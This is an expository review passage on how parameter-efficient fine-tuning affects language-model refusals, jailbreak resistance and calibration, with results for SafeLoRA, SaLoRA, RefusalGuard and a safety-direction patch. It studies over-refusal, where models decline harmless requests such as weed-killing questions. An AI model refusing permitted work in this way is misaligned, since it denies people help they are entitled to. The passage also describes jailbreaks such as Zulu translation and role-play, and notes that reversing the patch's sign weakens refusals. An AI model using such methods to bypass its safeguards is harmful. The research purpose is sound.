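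Developers can also ask for confidence in a form that the training didn't use. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence as a number also made it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. It didn't, and training the model to make that choice didn't improve its numerical confidence either. Each kind of training seems to have taught a particular way of reporting confidence rather than a general sense of what the model knows.

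The result can also depend on how researchers compute confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* applied 12 confidence measures to six models on three datasets, before and after supervised fine-tuning. Calibration improved in 104 of the 216 combinations, so two developers who each checked only one, different measure could reach opposite conclusions.

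## Which training choices limit the side effects?

A developer can try to limit side effects by changing the training data or objective, restricting what the adapter can alter, or patching the model after training. Most published methods aim only to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Several do this but also cause *over-refusal*, where the model declines harmless requests.

### Adding safety examples

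The simplest way to protect refusals is to add dangerous requests with safe answers to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this with LoRA adapters for three base models. They combined 20,000 Alpaca examples with 100 to 2,000 dangerous requests, which GPT-3.5 had answered safely, mostly by refusing. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without much loss of ability on standard tests.

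These base models had no safety training, so the experiment shows that a few examples can teach a model to refuse, but not how many an aligned model needs to keep its existing refusals.

With too many safety examples, the models also refused harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?"

### Stock refusal phrases

Much of this over-refusal seems to come from the stock phrases that open most safe answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers trained QLoRA adapters for four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data. Most of the safe answers began with a statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason. The researchers removed or changed these parts and tested the models on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones that look harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B,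 the results were:

| Safe answers in training | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Stock statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| One of 15 different statements, and reason | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

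When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on statements and reasons apologised and declined. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions, but still responded with a warning when asked about blowing up a house.

A stock statement is the same after every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a few suspicious words. A reason for not counterfeiting money has to be about counterfeiting, so the answer depends on what the user asked. Placing "Thank you for asking!" before every reason caused nearly as much over-refusal as an apology did, even though the phrase is not a refusal. Repetition therefore seems to matter more than the phrase's meaning, although varying the wording removed only part of the problem.

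The researchers also attached the stock statement only to training requests containing one word, such as "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. The drop was largest for "money", from 60% to 36%, but the share of money questions answered fell to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word. Each word had only 50 questions, and the smallest drop, for "kill", amounts to three questions, so the overall pattern supports the explanation better than the result for any single word.

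Leaving out the statement slightly raised compliance on one of the two harmful sets, from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral-7B. On four sets of disguised or especially difficult harmful requests, average compliance was about the same with and without the statement. Developers who leave it out also need a judge that recognizes refusals consisting only of a reason, which a program that searches for "I'm sorry" would miss. As in Bianchi and colleagues' study, the models had no earlier safety training, so it's uncertain whether the same data would preserve an aligned model's refusals equally well.

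### Training only on refusals

Over-refusal is far worse when the training data contain only refusals. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for six aligned models. They trained each adapter on about 700 harmful requests from a single category, such as crime or hate, with refusals as the target answers. The adapted models refused 93–100% of harmful requests in that category, but they also refused 18.6–99.2% of harmless requests, up from at most 1.4% before training.

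The rank-one illustration predicts this failure. When every target answer is a refusal, an adapter can fit the data by shifting the model towards refusing whatever the user asks, and no training example penalises that shift. These adapters would get excellent scores on a test that used only harmful requests.

Kasliwal and colleagues avoid most of the problem by training two copies of the model on the same harmful requests, one to refuse and one to comply. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, which cancels changes common to both, and add the difference to the original model. They also restrict training to less than 5% of the weights, chosen for their effect on refusal. When the method targeted crime in Gemma 3 4B, the edited model refused 90.8% of harmful requests and 2.8% of harmless ones, compared with 99.8% and 57.0% for an adapter trained only to refuse. The method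 worked less well for health, where the model refused 52.2% of the requests it should have declined and 9.6% of harmless ones.

A simpler option is to include ordinary requests with helpful answers in the training data, especially requests that look dangerous but aren't. The source of the answers also matters. In Fraser and colleagues' control, training a model on answers it had written itself hardly weakened its refusals.

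### Changing the objective

The same data can also have different side effects under different training objectives. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives with identical LoRA settings. They measured how often five *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, succeeded against the tuned models. One jailbreak translated the request into Zulu, and another asked the model to play a role. The table gives the average success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on GSM8K, with 95% intervals:

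| Objective | What it adds to ordinary training | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing | 8.5% ± 1.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Replaces single target answers with pairs of better and worse answers | 9.1% ± 1.3 |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Keeps the target answers and adds such pairs | 6.8% ± 1.0 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | A marker for safe or unsafe before each prompt | 9.5% ± 1.4 |
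| Inoculation prompting | Instructions in some prompts that explicitly ask for bad behaviour | 10.1% ± 1.4 |
| KL penalty | A penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities | 11.5% ± 1.6 |

These averages combine training runs of different lengths, which hides Vennemeyer and colleagues' main finding. The objectives hardly differed in safety after 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, but by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, jailbreak success had risen most steeply under supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After 800,000 tokens, jailbreak success was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but ORPO's mathematics accuracy was much lower, at 60.0% compared with 73.5%.

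The averages still matter to a developer who doesn't know in advance how long training will last. Supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest rate on GSM8K, and the KL penalty, which the paper recommends for safety, had the highest. On the other three datasets (engineering, law and cybersecurity), the intervals for all six objectives overlapped. ORPO's training data also contained extra information, because the worse answers included unsafe ones. This can't fully explain ORPO's result, since DPO was also trained with unsafe answers and did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

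Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested for *persona drift*, here a growing tendency to endorse statements associated with narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. This tendency clearly increased after long training with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, even though the training data were harmless. With ORPO and the KL penalty, they found no statistically significant drift. Inoculation prompting did well on jailbreaks in long runs but badly on persona drift, so neither test can replace the other.

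### Restricting the adapter

Another approach is to keep the data and objective but limit the directions in which the adapter can change the model. Suppose an adapter's update has a component of 3 along a direction linked to safety and 4 along an unrelated one. Three methods treat this update, (3, 4), differently:

- SafeLoRA may replace it with (3, 0).
- SaLoRA replaces it with (0, 4).
- RefusalGuard leaves it free to change but adds a penalty proportional to 3² = 9.

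**SafeLoRA** takes the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's in each layer, which shows what alignment training changed. When an adapter's update deviates too far from the directions in that difference, the method replaces the update with its projection onto them (*Safe LoRA*, 2024). For example, if the update is (3, 4) and its projection is (3, 0), their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 triggers the replacement and a threshold of 0.5 doesn't. The method needs no extra data or training, but it needs the base model's weights and a suitable threshold. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which used SafeLoRA as a comparison, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

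The projection can preserve the part of an update that reverses the alignment change. In the example, an update of (−3, 4) becomes (−3, 0), so the partial reversal remains. This may help explain why, in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, SafeLoRA improved safety after training on GSM8K but not on Science10k.

**SaLoRA** makes nearly the opposite choice. It identifies the directions in a layer's output that matter for safe answers and prevents the adapter from writing to them. If the columns of U are those directions, the update BA becomes

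(I − UUᵀ)BA

where I leaves a vector unchanged and UUᵀ picks out its safety-related part. SafeLoRA and SaLoRA can both be reasonable because they define the safety directions differently. The difference between aligned and base weights includes everything that alignment training taught, such as following instructions, whereas U is meant to cover safety alone.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested SaLoRA on two aligned models. They trained each for one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples, then repeated the training with 250 harmful examples in the mix. These are the refusal rates on 100 harmful requests:

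| Model | Before training | LoRA, Alpaca | SaLoRA, Alpaca | LoRA, with harmful data | SaLoRA, with harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 95% | 99% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100% | 99% | 99% | 6% | 12% |

The Alpaca results conflict. Plain LoRA made Llama refuse more often and left Qwen almost unchanged, whereas Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of Cao and colleagues' main LoRA runs. Too little training probably doesn't explain the difference, since Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 examples per run. The learning rate or adapter placement could matter.

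Llama's starting figure may be too low. In another test in the same study, the model refused only 74% of 50 harmful requests before training, and Li and colleagues detected those refusals by searching for keywords. If they scored the SaLoRA test the same way, Alpaca training could have raised the measured rate by changing how the model words its refusals. Paramkusham's first scoring program had a similar flaw.

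Plain LoRA did little or no damage to refusals in the Alpaca test, so the test can't show that SaLoRA prevents such damage. SaLoRA's lead on Llama is four requests out of 100, which could easily be chance. The comparison also included no harmless requests, so some of the increase from 82% to 99% could be over-refusal. Plain LoRA clearly reduced refusals only when the training data included harmful examples, and SaLoRA prevented little of that loss.

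**RefusalGuard** penalizes changes to a model's refusal-related hidden-state directions instead of forbidding them. Asif and Amiri built it on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), a PEFT method that learns small edits to a frozen model's hidden states. They first find the directions associated with refusal in the aligned model's hidden states. During training, they add a penalty to the loss equal to a constant λ times the squared length of the part of each edit that lies along those directions. Edits in other directions are not penalized.

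For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared it with plain LoRA on three harmless datasets:

| Training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

A separate test suggests that the gain comes from the penalty rather than from using ReFT instead of LoRA. With λ = 0, which is ordinary ReFT, harmful compliance was 41% and task performance was 78.1%. At λ = 0.1, they fell to 12% and 77.2%, and at λ = 0.5 to 7% and 74.9%. The moderate penalty of λ = 0.1 therefore gave most of the reduction in harmful compliance with little loss in task performance.

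RefusalGuard's safety scores conflict, as they did for plain LoRA. After GSM8K training, its model refused 96.5% of the AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its answers received a top or near-top rating for harmfulness. Asif and Amiri don't report how often the model declines harmless requests, which matters for a method designed to preserve refusals.

### Patching a finished model

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may not have its training data. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, propose a patch for this situation that needs no training. They average the aligned model's hidden states for harmful prompts, just before the answer begins, and subtract the average for harmless prompts. Scaled to length 1, the result is a safety direction v. The patch changes a weight matrix W to

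W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW measures how much of the layer's output lies along v, and the patch adds λ times that amount. With λ = 0.2, a component of 1.0 becomes 1.2. The update has rank 1, so you can store it as a LoRA adapter and remove it later. One patch can work for every model fine-tuned from the same aligned model.

Han and Takahashi applied it to public models of four sizes. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table gives the average change in points:

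| Fine-tuned from | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Harmless requests answered | General ability | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

In every group, safety improved but the models answered fewer harmless requests. The patch addressed the wrong problem for the small Qwen models, which were already as safe as the aligned model on average (64.7 points against 64.0). Their score for answering harmless requests had fallen from 46.4 to 26.3, and the patch lowered it further, to 24.4. A developer should therefore find out which behaviour has changed before choosing a repair.

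The patch also made some models worse, which the averages don't show. Three of the eight small Llama models lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on the mean of the four scores. For one of them, the choice of harmless prompts seems to be the cause. The original set included requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, and subtracting their average may have made the patched model less likely to answer them. When Alpaca prompts replaced this set, the model gained 0.5 points instead of losing 1.8.

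Han and Takahashi compared two other repairs on the small Llama models. RESTA, which adds a vector of weight differences, matched the patch's mean gain of 2.3 points and slightly increased the number of harmless requests answered. It improved safety by 5.9 points, less than the patch did. SafetyLock, which changes hidden states while the model runs, improved safety by 5.8 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 13.8 points.

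These figures are imprecise because the three language models that labelled the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using just one of them as the judge could turn a measured safety gain into a measured loss. The tested models also included an untuned base model, models trained on harmful data and models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, so the averages don't describe ordinary adapter training. Anyone who obtains the patch can also reverse its sign to weaken refusals.

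### Format, hedging and calibration

The studies of these methods measure safety and task performance, but not calibration or the number of hedges or disclaimers. A few of their results are relevant to answer format.

The best of these comes from Kasliwal and colleagues, who used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Their edit for crime lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 73.9% to 73.0%. But a model that still obeys explicit format instructions may have changed its default format. For SafeLoRA, the only evidence is Vishnubhotla and colleagues' observation that it reduced incoherent answers after training on short-answer tasks.

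Other results are hard to interpret. In *Refuse without Refusal*, removing the stock statement lowered Llama's exact-match score on MMLU from 52.3% to 46.5% but raised Mistral's from 46.6% to 50.9%. The two versions of each model differed only in the wording of 256 safety answers, which contain little of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so the score changes are more likely due to format than knowledge. Asif and Amiri report exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, but it was higher on GSM8K (81.2% against 79.3% for RefusalGuard), so it can't be used to check format.

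Of these methods, only the KL penalty has evidence on calibration, and it comes from a different study. Li and Wagle's larger model was better calibrated with a similar penalty than with plain LoRA, though only in a single training run. The penalty covers all of the model's token probabilities, so it could in principle also preserve hedges and format. But it applies only to the prompts used in training, so a developer who wants to preserve medical disclaimers would have to include medical questions.

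Methods that protect only refusal directions don't restrict the adapter's other changes, so a model trained on single-letter answers may still stop writing sentences. A developer needs a separate remedy for that, such as the two-stage format method, and perhaps a Bayesian adapter for overconfidence. How well such remedies work together is unknown.

Safety examples might teach the model to associate full sentences with refusals. If a developer adds refusals to a dataset of single-letter answers, the refusals will be the only full sentences in the data. The model could then learn to write sentences for dangerous requests and single letters for everything else, and a safety test would not detect this. Adding some harmless open questions, with answers written by the aligned model, should make this less likely.
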